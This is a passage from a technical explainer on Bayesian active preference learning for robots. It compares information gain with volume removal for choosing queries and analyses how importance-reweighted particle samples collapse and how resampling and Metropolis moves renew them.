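For any one query, the information gain estimate is too low on average when M is small. Entropy is concave, so random error in p̄ lowers H(p̄) on average, while the average of the H(pᵢ) is unbiased. With a single sample, the two terms are equal, so the estimated gain is zero for every query. If the algorithm drew M independent samples from a population made up of only the four vectors in the driving example, the estimate would be too low by about 0.21/M bits on average, or 0.002 bits with 100 samples.

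Random error is larger than that. The standard error of the same estimate is about 0.014 bits with 100 samples and 0.005 bits with 1,000. The highest of 500,000 noisy scores probably has a positive error, so it overstates the chosen query's real gain. More samples reduce this bias, and rescoring the best few candidates with a fresh set of samples gives a fairer estimate.

The nested calculation used when the answer model's parameters are unknown is biased upward, even for a fixed query. It subtracts the logarithm of an average over fresh samples, and sampling noise makes that logarithm too low on average.

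### Two identical trajectories

Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice. Then ψ is zero, and for every w the user picks the first one with probability one half, so the answer carries no information about w. The entropy is one bit both for the answer distribution averaged over the samples and for each sample's own distribution, so the information gain is zero. But the volume removed is 0.5, the highest possible value, because either answer halves the density at every point of the ball. This removes half the mass without changing the shape of the posterior.

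The table extends the driving example to queries that test the same feature with larger and smaller differences. Its last column uses the surrogate likelihood, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), instead of the Bradley-Terry model.

| Feature difference ψ | Average probability of choosing the first trajectory | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed, Bradley-Terry | Volume removed, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
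| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.537 | 0.018 | 0.463 | 0.065 |
| (2, 0) | 0.611 | 0.224 | 0.389 | 0.175 |
| (8, 0) | 0.627 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.248 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, volume removal ranks these four queries in the reverse order of information gain. As the trajectories become more alike, the probability each sample assigns to either answer approaches 1/2, and so does the average over the samples.

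Bıyık and colleagues prove the general result. If the probabilities of K answers add up to one, their squares add up to at least 1/K, so no query can have an expected loss of more than 1 − 1/K. A query with K identical trajectories reaches this limit. (One line of the proof averages the squared probabilities, whereas the sample formula squares the averages, but the bound holds for both.)

The theorem describes the identical query as "the global solution", but other queries can tie with it. Any query whose answer probabilities average to an even split over the samples gets the same score. This includes a query that divides the samples into two equal groups with opposite and certain answers, which would provide a full bit of information. Volume removal doesn't distinguish that query from the identical one, and the paper uses this same comparison to explain the flaw.

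Exact duplicates are easy to filter out, but near-duplicates are harder. In one paper's example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate and starts with a uniform prior from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This divides the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two motions apart. A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second divides the range at the same point and is much easier to answer.

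*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) likewise finds that volume removal falls short when many trajectories are similar. The robot is very unsure which of two similar trajectories is better, so the query removes a lot of volume, but the person is unsure too, so their answer reveals little. Bıyık and colleagues also say in their description of the APReL library that volume removal often produces queries with very similar trajectories.

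### The surrogate likelihood avoids the failure

With the surrogate, the identical pair removes no mass because both answers have a value of one at every w. For ψ = (2,0), choosing the first trajectory removes mass only from the fourth sample, which gives that trajectory the lower reward. The fourth sample loses 0.699 of its mass, an average of 0.175 over all four samples. Choosing the second trajectory removes an average of 0.416, so the smaller value is 0.175. In the table, the surrogate ranks the queries in the same order as information gain.

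This does not contradict the theorem, because its proof requires the answer probabilities to add up to one, and the two surrogate values for the identical pair add up to two. The failure therefore occurs when volume removal is combined with a proper answer model, but not in every program called volume removal.

Bıyık and Sadigh use one symbol for both the surrogate and the answer probability in their query objective, so it's unclear from the paper which function scored the queries. The choice can reverse the ranking, so it's worth checking the code before reproducing or comparing these results.

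It may also affect the explanation for volume removal's earlier successes. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the method worked because the optimisation is non-convex, so solvers stopped at local optima that were more informative than the global optimum, a useless query comparing identical trajectories. But if a program also used the surrogate to score queries, identical trajectories were not an optimum.

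The surrogate is still a rough measure of information, because it gives a score of zero to any query on which no two samples prefer opposite trajectories. Suppose only the samples (1,0) and (0,1) remain, and ψ = (3,0). A person who cares about distance chooses the first trajectory 95 per cent of the time, and one who cares about speed chooses at random. The answer carries 0.21 bits, but the query scores zero because choosing the first trajectory removes no surrogate mass. Information gain with the exact Bradley-Terry model takes about as much computation and has neither fault.

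### The "About Equal" answer

Another partial remedy is to let people say that two trajectories are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward a person can notice. If w·ψ is the difference in reward, the person chooses the first trajectory with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ − w·ψ)), the second with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ + w·ψ)), and "About Equal" with the remaining probability.

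They set δ = 1 and say that the extra answer stops the identical query from being a global optimum, which is true for that value. The identical query gives "About Equal" a probability of 0.462 and each trajectory 0.269, so its expected loss is 0.642. The maximum for three answers is 0.667, which a query can reach if the samples split evenly between w·ψ of about 1.3 and −1.3.

But whether the remedy works depends on δ. When δ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, a pair of identical trajectories gives each of the three answers a probability of one third and is again a global optimum of volume removal. Information gain is zero for identical trajectories at any δ.

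### Why information gain favours questions people can answer

Information gain is the entropy of the averaged answer minus the average entropy of each sample's answer. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say, and the second measures how unsure the person would be when answering. The best queries are therefore those where the sampled reward functions imply different answers, each with high probability.

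For the identical pair, the robot's uncertainty and the person's are both one bit, so the information gain is zero. For a query that splits the samples into two equal and certain groups, the robot's uncertainty is again one bit but the person's is zero, so the information gain is one bit. Bıyık and colleagues argued for information gain because it distinguishes these two cases, and in their simulations it led to faster learning than volume removal.

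The preference for easy questions holds only on average over the posterior. In the driving example, a person with weights (0,1) cares only about speed and has no basis for choosing between two trajectories with the same speed. The query still scores well because a person with the weights in either of two of the other three samples would have a strong preference based on distance.

The estimate of which queries are easy to answer is also only as good as the answer model, as the paper acknowledges. If the robot shows two long motions that differ greatly in one feature, the model predicts a confident answer, but a person who has not noticed the difference will still be guessing. The paper mentions that one could give the person's uncertainty extra weight, or add a cost for queries that are hard to interpret. Its own cost function favours pairs that differ mainly in a single feature.

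### The guarantee for greedy selection

Volume removal has diminishing returns. Each answer multiplies the remaining mass at every w by a factor of at most one, so an answer never removes more mass from a given w than it would have removed earlier. Functions with this property are called submodular, and for them, choosing greedily, one query at a time, is provably not far from the best.

The theorem in Bıyık and Sadigh extends the guarantee described earlier to batches. With b queries in a batch, greedy selection is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95 per cent, that means thirty times as many questions with batches of ten, compared with three times as many for single queries. The proof relies on the single best query always being in the batch and assumes that the other nine remove nothing,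 so real batches do much better than the bound.

The theorem assumes that answers and updates follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that sampling w introduces no error, that the pool of trajectory pairs contains the best possible query, and that the optimisation finds it. With 1,000 samples, many of the 500,000 candidates will have scores closer together than the standard error of p̄. The theorem does not quantify how much less volume the algorithm removes when it picks among them more or less at random.

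A more basic problem with this guarantee is that a robot can satisfy it without learning anything. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a robot that shows identical trajectories ten times removes 1,023/1,024 of the original volume, or 99.9 per cent, which comfortably satisfies the bound.

Bıyık and colleagues prove a similar bound for information gain. This bound is more meaningful because it concerns information rather than volume. However, their proof assumes a set of queries fixed in advance, whereas the robot chooses each query after receiving the previous answer. Information gain does not always have diminishing returns when each query depends on earlier answers.

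For example, the person answering a robot's questions could be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and answers without error. A question that separates A from the other two has an information gain of 0.469 bits, and one that separates C from the other two has a gain of 0.286 bits. If the robot asks the first question and the answer rules out A, the gain of the second rises to 1 bit.

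The same example shows a limit of the paper's stopping rule. The paper subtracts a cost from the gain of each question and proves that the robot should stop exactly when no question has a positive net value. If each question costs 0.5 bits, neither is worth asking now, so the rule stops the robot. But the robot could ask about A, and then ask about C only if the answer rules A out. This plan has an expected gain of 0.569 bits and an expected cost of 0.55 bits, so it is worth following. The loss from stopping too early is tiny here, and the rule remains a sensible default. Noise in the scores has the opposite effect, because an overestimated best score keeps the robot asking.

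### Maximum regret

Both objectives favour questions that reduce uncertainty about w, but often the person only cares whether the robot behaves well, and many different reward weights can lead to the same behaviour. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) shows this in a driving task with 3,000 random weight vectors. The errors of the vectors were spread evenly, but the errors of the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. Questions that separate two vectors in the same cluster take the person's time without changing what the car does.

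They therefore choose queries by regret. Their model assigns each path a cost instead of a reward, so a person's best path is the one with the lowest cost. Suppose the robot plans the best path for weights w_A, but the person's true weights are w_B. The regret is the cost of that path under w_B, divided by the lowest possible cost under w_B. The algorithm adds this to the regret with w_A and w_B swapped, multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of w_A and w_B, and searches for the pair with the highest result. It then shows the person the best path for each vector in that pair. The search can ignore the posterior's normalising constant because it scales every pair's result equally.

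In the driving example, suppose the car can achieve any feature vector of length at most one. The best trajectory for a weight vector of length one has features equal to that vector. If regret is the difference in reward instead of the ratio of costs, the total regret for two weight vectors is the squared distance between them. Among the sampled pairs, the highest total is 3.2, for (1,0) and (−0.6,0.8), so the robot would compare a drive that keeps its distance with a fast drive close to other cars. That query has an information gain of 0.227 bits, so regret and information gain nearly agree in this small case.

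Wilde and colleagues sample a set of weight vectors and plan the best path for each in advance. With 1,000 samples, this takes 1,000 runs of a motion planner, but comparing the 499,500 possible pairs afterwards takes little computation. In simulations, the method learned the desired behaviour more efficiently than a competing state-of-the-art technique. Its questions were also easier to answer, partly because the method chooses paths that differ a lot in cost. The learner assumed a constant error rate, but the simulated users made more mistakes on similar paths, so the method tolerated at least one kind of error in its model of how users answer.

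The evaluation somewhat favours maximum regret because it scores the learned path rather than the learned weights. That seems to be the right measure for a robot with one known task. Maximum regret is less suitable when planning is slow, or when the robot will later use the reward for something other than finding a single best path.

### Learning only up to equivalent behaviour

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer specify which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors are equivalent for the designer's purpose, for instance because they rank a set of trajectories the same way. The algorithm then picks the query that maximizes the expected value of f for two random draws from the updated posterior.

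As with information gain, this seems to require new samples for every candidate and every answer, and Bayes' rule again avoids it. The score is

Σ over answers of E[P(answer | w) · P(answer | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)]

where every expectation is over the current posterior. One set of samples is enough for all the candidates, and the algorithm does not need a motion planner unless f itself requires one.

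Suppose the car in the driving example will only have to choose between two trajectories with a feature difference of (1,−1). The first has the higher reward under the samples (1,0) and (0.8,0.6), and the second has the higher reward under the other two. Let f be one if the same trajectory has the higher reward under two samples and zero otherwise. Two samples drawn at random currently agree with probability 0.5. The query ψ = (2,0) raises the expected probability of agreement to 0.627, while a query with two identical trajectories leaves it at 0.5.

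Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their score if f can depend on the answers so far. They tested three versions of f in a synthetic environment, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. Their method's largest improvement over information gain was 85 per cent, at learning rewards that transfer to a new domain. One would expect the biggest advantage in transfer, because information gain ignores which trajectories the robot will meet after training.

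The method has a near-optimality guarantee only for choices of f that give diminishing returns in the adaptive setting. It also takes more computation than information gain, because its expectation is over pairs of samples. With 1,000 samples, a direct calculation has a million terms per answer for each candidate query, compared with a thousand for information gain. Scoring a pool of 500,000 queries would take about 5 × 10¹¹ terms per answer, so a designer who wants this objective will probably need fewer samples or a smaller pool.

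## Can old samples be reweighted after each answer, and why do they collapse?

A new answer multiplies the posterior by a single Bradley-Terry factor, so the existing samples are still in roughly the right places. The algorithm can keep those samples and reweight them instead of running a new Markov chain. This method, sequential importance reweighting, is fast and easy to program, but it only works for a limited number of answers, and for fewer when the questions are more informative.

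### Updating the importance weights

The algorithm starts with M samples from the prior, each with an importance weight of 1/M. After every answer it does two things:

1. Multiply each particle's importance weight by the probability of the answer under that particle's reward weights: aᵢ ← aᵢ · P(answer | wᵢ).
2. Divide all the importance weights by their sum.

Updating the weights one answer at a time relies on the answers being independent given w, which *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) states as an assumption. The sampled reward vectors stay fixed. After n answers, each vector's importance weight is proportional to the product of the n answer probabilities, as if all the answers had arrived together.

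The four particles in the driving example had importance weights of 0.360, 0.340, 0.205 and 0.095 after one answer in favour of the first trajectory. The usual measure of how many particles still count is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σᵢ aᵢ²

The effective sample size equals M when all the importance weights are the same, and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Here it is 3.4 out of 4. If the person gives the same answer to the same query ten times, the importance weights become 0.637, 0.360, 0.002 and about one in a million, and the effective sample size falls to 1.9. In this state, called degeneracy, the computer still stores the last two particles and evaluates them for every candidate query, but they have almost no influence on any average.

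Reweighting is the core of the particle filter, a method engineers often use to track changing quantities, such as a robot's position. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, note that repeated importance sampling leads to a large variance in the importance weights. In a tracking problem, the filter also moves every particle to a new place at each step, according to a model of the motion. The standard model of preference learning treats the person's reward weights as fixed, so it has no motion model to move the particles.

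### How much computation it saves

With 1,000 particles, each update takes 1,000 evaluations of the answer model, however many answers came before it. Processing 150 answers therefore takes 150,000 evaluations, compared with 46 million for rerunning the chain after each answer. *QUIVER* (2026), which learns a user's preferences during evolutionary optimisation, gives this reduction as a reason for using particles instead of MCMC.

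Sequential updating can be slower than MCMC. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) tests a sequential method on simulated comparisons from 200 users, who arrive one at a time. The method took an average of 2.0 minutes per dataset, while a single MCMC run on all the data took 7.3 seconds. The sequential method was also slightly less accurate. Its average estimate of a parameter with a true value of 0.3 was 0.329, compared with 0.308 for MCMC.

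Two things make this result less discouraging for robotics. First, the ranking model is more complicated than a linear reward, and its particles need their own particle filters. Second, the single MCMC run gives a posterior only after the last user, whereas a robot that chooses its next question from the current posterior needs one after every answer. Rerunning MCMC after each of the 200 users would take about 12 minutes in total if its running time grows in proportion to the number of users.

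### Why good questions use up the particles

If people never make mistakes and the robot always asks a question that divides the remaining particles in half, each answer rules out half of them. Starting from 1,000 particles, 500 remain after one answer, 250 after two, and about one after ten.

Poorly chosen questions eliminate far fewer particles. If 95 per cent of 1,000 particles correctly predict the person's answer, 950 remain. Ten questions like this leave about 600, but the robot also learns much less.

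The connection between learning and degeneracy also holds for noisy answers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the distribution that supplied the samples, by averaging the log ratio of the posterior density to the sampling density over the posterior. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) define expected information gain as the expected divergence of the next posterior from the current one, which equals the mutual information that robots use to score queries. Over a series of questions, the expected gains add up to the expected divergence of the final posterior from the prior. An algorithm that picks the most informative question therefore also picks the one expected to move the posterior furthest from its old samples.

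The same limit appears if we treat the particles as a list of candidate values for w. A list of 1,000 equally likely vectors has an entropy of 9.97 bits. If each answer provides half a bit on average, about 20 answers use up all of it, and later answers have no candidates left to distinguish.

### How many particles a series of answers needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions, accurate estimation takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the divergence in natural units. If D is in bits, the number is about 2ᴰ. Twenty answers at half a bit each provide 10 bits, so the robot needs about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, particles. After forty such answers, it needs about a million.

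The lower limit follows from considering the region where the posterior density is more than 100 times the prior density. This region can contain at most 1 per cent of the prior probability, because otherwise its posterior probability would exceed one. If ten particles are drawn from the prior, the chance that any of them falls there is therefore at most 10 per cent. After 10 bits of information, most of the posterior may well lie in that region. If no particle falls there, the algorithm gives the region a probability of zero, and reweighting cannot correct this.

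The figure of 1,024 is only a threshold, so it isn't safe to rely on. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems are more precise than the threshold in their abstract. The theorems also depend on how much the log density ratio varies across the posterior.

In an idealised example, each question splits the prior evenly and independently of the other questions, and the person answers wrongly 11 per cent of the time, so each answer provides half a bit of information. After 20 questions, a typical draw from the true posterior agrees with about 18 of the answers. A typical particle from the prior agrees with 10, and the best of 1,000 such particles agrees with about 17. The best particle therefore fits the answers slightly worse than a typical posterior draw, yet it probably has a large share of the importance weight.

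Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, instead use ρ, the average over the posterior of the density ratio itself rather than of its logarithm. With N particles, the effective sample size is approximately N/ρ. They also cite a guarantee that the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/N for any quantity between −1 and 1. In the idealised example, every answer multiplies ρ by 1.61.

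| Answers | Total information (bits) | Threshold, 2 to the power of the bits | ρ | Effective sample size of 1,000 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 620 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 11 | 93 |
| 10 | 5 | 32 | 116 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 13,400 | a few |

The robot would need about 1.3 million particles to have an effective sample size of 100 after 20 answers. That is far more than the threshold of 1,024, because a few very large density ratios can dominate ρ but have less influence on the average logarithm.

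Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that measures like ρ often call for far more samples than necessary. In one of their examples, each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the samples are used to estimate quantities for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The divergence formula gives about 3,700 samples, and the variance formula gives 2.8 million. The stricter measure is still useful for choosing queries, because the standard error of a predicted answer probability is at most roughly 0.5/√ESS. With an effective sample size of 9, that limit is 0.17, which is too large to rank candidates reliably.

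*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. In the driving example, the two versions give similar values, 3.6 and 3.4 after one answer, and 1.95 and 1.87 after ten.

### More features

Suppose the prior is uniform over the unit ball and the posterior has become a round Gaussian well inside it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for every reward weight. Then ρ is 25 for two features, about 310 for four and about 16,000 for eight. A robot that started with 1,000 particles would have an effective sample size of 40 with two features and 3 with four. With eight features, it would need 1.6 million particles for an effective sample size of 100.

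Sanz-Alonso and Wang find the same exponential growth in problems where each unknown quantity has its own noisy measurement. On average, each additional measurement multiplies ρ by 1 + λ, where λ measures the prior variance relative to the noise variance. When λ is 1.3, the average ρ is 28 with four unknowns and 783 with eight. In their simulations, increasing the number of samples with the square of the number of unknowns did not prevent collapse, but increasing it in proportion to ρ made collapse much less frequent.

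Extra features are a problem because the robot has to ask more questions to learn all of the reward weights equally well. They don't make each answer more damaging, since a two-way answer provides at most one bit on average, however many features there are. Ten answers therefore can't add more than ten bits to the expected divergence. Sanz-Alonso and Wang similarly distinguish the number of parameters from a problem's "intrinsic dimension", which can be much lower if some parameters matter little or the data contain no information about them.

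### An overconfident answer model

The algorithm can also lose particles too quickly because its likelihood overstates how reliable the answers are. In the idealised example, if the person still errs 11 per cent of the time but the designer sets the error rate to 1 per cent, ρ is about 700,000 after 20 answers instead of 13,400. In a Bradley-Terry model, too large a rationality coefficient or badly scaled features can cause the same problem.

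In the linear problems that Sanz-Alonso and Wang study, ρ, and with it the required sample size, grows as the noise level to the power −k, where k is the number of measurements. With five measurements, once the noise is small enough, halving it multiplies the required sample size by 32. They tested this by running importance sampling 400 times in each of 18 settings and recording the largest normalised weight in each run. When the sample size grew as the fourth power of the inverse noise level, one sample's weight increasingly dominated. When it grew as the sixth power, collapse became much less likely. Both results are consistent with the predicted fifth power.

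Overconfidence would speed up degeneracy even if the person made no mistakes, and mistakes make it worse. With an assumed error rate of 11 per cent, a wrong answer reduces the weight of particles near the truth by a factor of 8, relative to particles that agree with the answer. With an assumed rate of 1 per cent, the factor is 99. Two mistakes in 20 answers therefore reduce the weight by a factor of 65 at the 11 per cent rate and 9,800 at the 1 per cent rate, relative to particles that agree with both mistakes.

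Merker and colleagues address one source of false confidence. Their answer model can leave out features that the robot assumes the person ignored when answering, so a particle's reward weights on those features don't affect its importance weight. If the assumption about attention is wrong, the model discards real evidence.

### Early mistakes

An early mistake can misdirect all the questions that follow. With an error rate of 11 per cent, the chance of at least one mistake in the first five answers is 44 per cent. If the model assumes error-free answers, one mistake gives every particle near the truth an importance weight of zero, and no later answer can raise that weight.

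A wrong answer does less damage under the Bradley-Terry model, because the model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. As long as the algorithm keeps all its particles, later correct answers can raise the weights of the right ones again. But the algorithm chooses later questions mainly to separate the particles that currently have high weight, so it may take a while to ask one that exposes the mistake.

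The loss becomes permanent if the program resamples, which means copying particles in proportion to their importance weights and dropping the others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 particles lie near the truth when a wrong answer arrives, and the other 980 are all consistent with it. Resampling leaves an average of about 2.5 particles near the truth if the assumed error rate is 11 per cent, but only 0.2 if it is 1 per cent.

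*HINT-Blimp* (2026) describes a robotic blimp that infers where a person wants it to go. Its filter keeps a minimum number of particles for each candidate goal, because it resamples after every update that carries evidence, and a single misleading cue could otherwise eliminate all the particles for the true goal. A preference learner can't copy this rule directly, because reward weights are continuous and don't form a short list of candidates.

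Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) use a different safeguard in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their filter adds up the importance weights before normalising them and resets if the total is too low. In a preference learner, this total would be the predicted probability of the answer the person gave. One low value may just reflect a mistaken answer, but several in a row suggest that the particles are in the wrong place or that the answer model is too confident.

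### What collapse does to query selection

The estimated information gain of a question depends on how much the predicted answers differ between particles. If all the surviving particles are at the same w, the estimate is zero for every candidate question, including those that would be very informative under the true posterior.

A robot that subtracts a penalty for each question will then stop asking, as if it had finished learning. Information gain is also close to zero when the answers really have settled what the person wants, so the robot can't distinguish that case from collapsed samples by the score alone. If the robot has no stopping rule, all the candidate questions tie and it chooses one arbitrarily.

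After a collapse, volume removal still scores queries differently, but the scores are not much use. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the highest score goes to any query whose two trajectories have equal reward under the surviving w. Even if the robot asks a good question, the answer has no effect, because the importance weight of the only remaining vector always normalises to one.

The final estimate tends to be worse when there are more features. Among 1,000 vectors drawn uniformly from the unit ball, the one closest in direction to the true reward weights typically has an alignment of about 0.99 with four features but only about 0.87 with eight. If only one particle survives, the robot's estimate is unlikely to be better aligned than this, and it may be worse because the survivor might not be the closest one.

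Query selection gets worse before the collapse is complete. With an effective sample size of 20, the algorithm in effect scores every candidate question with about 20 vectors. It favours questions that happen to split those vectors well, even if they would not split the true posterior. At this sample size, the standard error of a predicted answer probability can be as high as 0.11.

### Can the effective sample size be trusted?

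The effective sample size is the obvious warning sign, but the algorithm computes it from the same particles that may have missed the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a related check, based on the estimated variance, can fail. With high probability, the samples will pass it by a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem, even though some problems need far more samples than others. In the coin-tossing example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as the sample size increased to a million, but comparing it with the known error showed that it was misleading. They say that checks using normalised importance weights might have the same flaw, but they haven't proved it.

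Their alternative is the largest normalised importance weight, averaged over repeated simulations. They suggest, for example, treating the sample as large enough when this average is below 0.01. For a single set of particles, this test is stricter than requiring an effective sample size above 100, because a largest weight below 0.01 guarantees that size. In the driving example, the largest weight is 0.36 after one answer and 0.64 after ten.

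Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that their own check fails for a distribution with about half its probability on one point that the samples will almost certainly miss. A linear reward posterior is less likely to hide a peak like this. It is smooth and has a single peak, so particles closer to the peak usually have higher importance weights, and one of them starts to dominate when the particles are too sparse. A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable reason to act, while a high one is good but not conclusive evidence that the particles are adequate. Comparing the particles with an occasional fresh Markov chain is a more independent check.

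### Who reweights in practice?

Fukuda and Inoue use reweighting outside robotics, to estimate a population's preferences from survey answers. They estimate the share of people who would choose each of several products, rather than one person's reward weights. Each question asks a respondent to pick one product from a subset. The probability of picking a product is its share divided by the total share of the products shown.

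The simulated test of the method used seven products, 2,000 particles and 100 questions. After each answer, the method reweights and resamples the particles but never moves them, so any particle that remains after the last question is a copy of one of the 2,000 drawn at the start.

| How the method chose questions | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Information gain | 0.0152 |
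| Information gain × chance of a response, full search | 0.0119 |
| Information gain × chance of a response, partial search | 0.0117 |

Reweighting is attractive because it is fast. The full search took 2.76 seconds for the entire series, and the partial search took 2.28 seconds. Information gain alone did worse than random selection. Fukuda and Inoue had warned that it can favour informative questions that people are unlikely to answer. Multiplying information gain by the chance of a response corrects for this.

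It is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from degeneracy. If the prior was uniform, the nearest of 2,000 random vectors to a typical true vector would have a squared error of roughly 0.007, about half the size of the errors in the table. But limited data could also explain errors of this size. If 100 people each chose from all seven products, counting their choices would give an expected squared error of up to 0.0086. Repeating the simulation with 20,000 particles would help separate the two causes.

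*QUIVER* also reweights particles after each answer, but it resamples only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. In the idealised example with half-bit answers, ρ passes 2 at the second answer, so this rule would trigger resampling then.

Lee and colleagues keep a particle filter over linear reward weights, but it models what a human student believes about the reward of a robot teacher, which already knows the true weights. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier work by Huang and colleagues only updated the relative probabilities of a fixed set of reward functions, so it reweighted them without adding new ones. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a particle filter for the same kind of teaching problem.

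Robots that learn from preference queries mostly rerun MCMC instead of reweighting old samples. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) writes the posterior as a recursive update, in which each answer multiplies the previous distribution, but it draws new samples with adaptive Metropolis at every iteration. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019), which models simulated aircraft encounters, similarly runs MCMC on all the preferences so far after each answer. Bıyık and Sadigh's driving and manipulation experiments also use adaptive Metropolis. In *I Know What You Meant* (2020), a user study with three manipulation tasks, the robot learns from demonstrations rather than queries, but it also samples continuous reward weights with a Metropolis method.

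Running a new chain after each answer seems sensible for a linear reward with a few features, where the chain is often not the slowest part of the loop. Reweighting is more useful when each evaluation takes a lot of computation, or when the robot has to respond immediately after an answer. Even then, with 1,000 particles and answers that each provide half a bit of information, the effective sample size falls below 100 after about five questions.

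## How are collapsed samples renewed?

A program renews collapsed particles by copying the ones that still have significant weight and then moving the copies apart. Moving them takes most of the computation. Statisticians call this procedure sequential Monte Carlo, and *Persistent Sampling* (2024) describes it as repeated reweighting, resampling and moving steps.

### Resampling

Resampling replaces M particles of unequal importance weight with M equally weighted ones. Del Moral and Doucet (2002) point out in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* that the standard schemes are all unbiased, meaning that a particle with importance weight aᵢ receives M·aᵢ copies on average. After one answer in the driving example, the four importance weights were 0.360, 0.340, 0.205 and 0.095, so the expected numbers of copies are 1.44, 1.36, 0.82 and 0.38.

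Multinomial resampling draws M new particles independently, choosing particle i each time with probability proportional to aᵢ. With four draws, the particle with the highest importance weight disappears 17 per cent of the time.

Systematic resampling draws one random number u between 0 and 1/M, then takes the particles at M evenly spaced positions along the running total of the importance weights, starting at u and moving up by 1/M each time. In the example, the running total is 0.360, 0.700, 0.905 and 1. If u is 0.10, the positions are 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, which gives two copies of the first particle and one each of the second and third. Each particle receives M·aᵢ copies, rounded up or down, so the particle with the largest weight always keeps at least one.

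Multinomial resampling loses particles even when their importance weights are equal and nothing needs resampling. Out of 1,000 such particles, it keeps only about 632, while systematic resampling keeps them all, which makes systematic resampling the better default.

Resampling adds random error under either scheme. Del Moral and Doucet note that an average over the resampled particles has a higher variance than the weighted average just before resampling. Programs therefore usually resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, often M/2. *A sequential particle filter method for static models* (Chopin, 2002) uses the variance of the importance weights as the trigger instead. The two tests are equivalent because, when the weights are scaled to average one, the effective sample size is M divided by one plus their variance. A threshold of M/2 therefore corresponds to a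 variance of one.

### Why copies stay copies

A preference learner has no motion model to separate copies of a weight vector, so the copies stay identical. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for State and Parameter Estimation* (2015) describes how the number of distinct particles then falls with each round until only copies of a single one remain, a loss called impoverishment.

Samples collapse quickly when the questions are informative. In the idealised example with 1,000 particles, where each answer gives half a bit of information, systematic resampling after the first answer keeps about 610 distinct particles, made up of all 500 that agree with the answer and about 110 of the 500 that don't. Multinomial resampling keeps about 515.

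According to Chopin, resampling does not protect against degeneracy. It saves computation on particles with little weight, but it also makes degeneracy harder to detect. With 1,000 particles, the effective sample size returns to 1,000 after every resampling, even if all the particles are copies of one vector. A program that resamples should therefore also report how many distinct vectors it has.

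### Moving the copies

*Following a moving target* (Gilks and Berzuini, 2001) proposed a method now known as resample-move. After resampling, each particle takes one or more Markov chain steps that target the current posterior. Chopin's sampler is a special case for fixed parameters, so it more closely matches preference learning.

In the driving example, after the person has given the same answer ten times, the vectors (1,0) and (0.8,0.6) hold 0.637 and 0.360 of the importance weight. Systematic resampling therefore produces two or three copies of the first, one or two of the second, and almost never anything else. The sampler might then propose moving one copy of (1,0) to (0.9,0.2). Each answer has probability 0.881 under the old vector and 0.858 under the new one, so the density ratio for ten answers is (0.858/0.881)¹⁰, or 0.77, and the copy moves with that probability. The other copies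 receive their own random proposals, so the copies separate.

Applying Metropolis steps to the resampled particles is valid because each step leaves the posterior unchanged, by the same balance that kept the 832 and 500 walkers in proportion. The particles already approximately follow the current posterior, so they don't need the burn-in that a new chain needs to reach it from its starting point.

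If the particles have missed the posterior altogether, a single Metropolis step won't move them to it. Many steps would, because each particle then runs as an ordinary Metropolis chain, but the method would lose its speed advantage. It's therefore best to resample and move the particles before the collapse, while a fair number still have non-negligible weight.

The moves also require the program to store every past answer. Reweighting uses only the newest answer because a particle's importance weight already reflects the earlier ones, but the program has to evaluate a newly proposed vector against every answer so far. Storing 50 answers with eight features takes only 400 numbers and 50 signs. The computation is larger, and Chopin calls the move the most demanding step for this reason. Storing each particle's log-density halves the work, since the program then needs to evaluate only the proposed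 vector.

### Choosing the proposal from the particles

An adaptive Metropolis chain has to estimate the shape of the posterior as it runs, whereas a set of particles provides it immediately through its weighted covariance V. A random-walk move can then use a Gaussian with covariance (2.4²/d)·V, the same scaling as before.

Chopin warns against judging such moves by their acceptance rate. With tiny steps, nearly every proposal is accepted, but the copies remain almost identical. There are then 1,000 distinct vectors, but they are hardly more informative than before.

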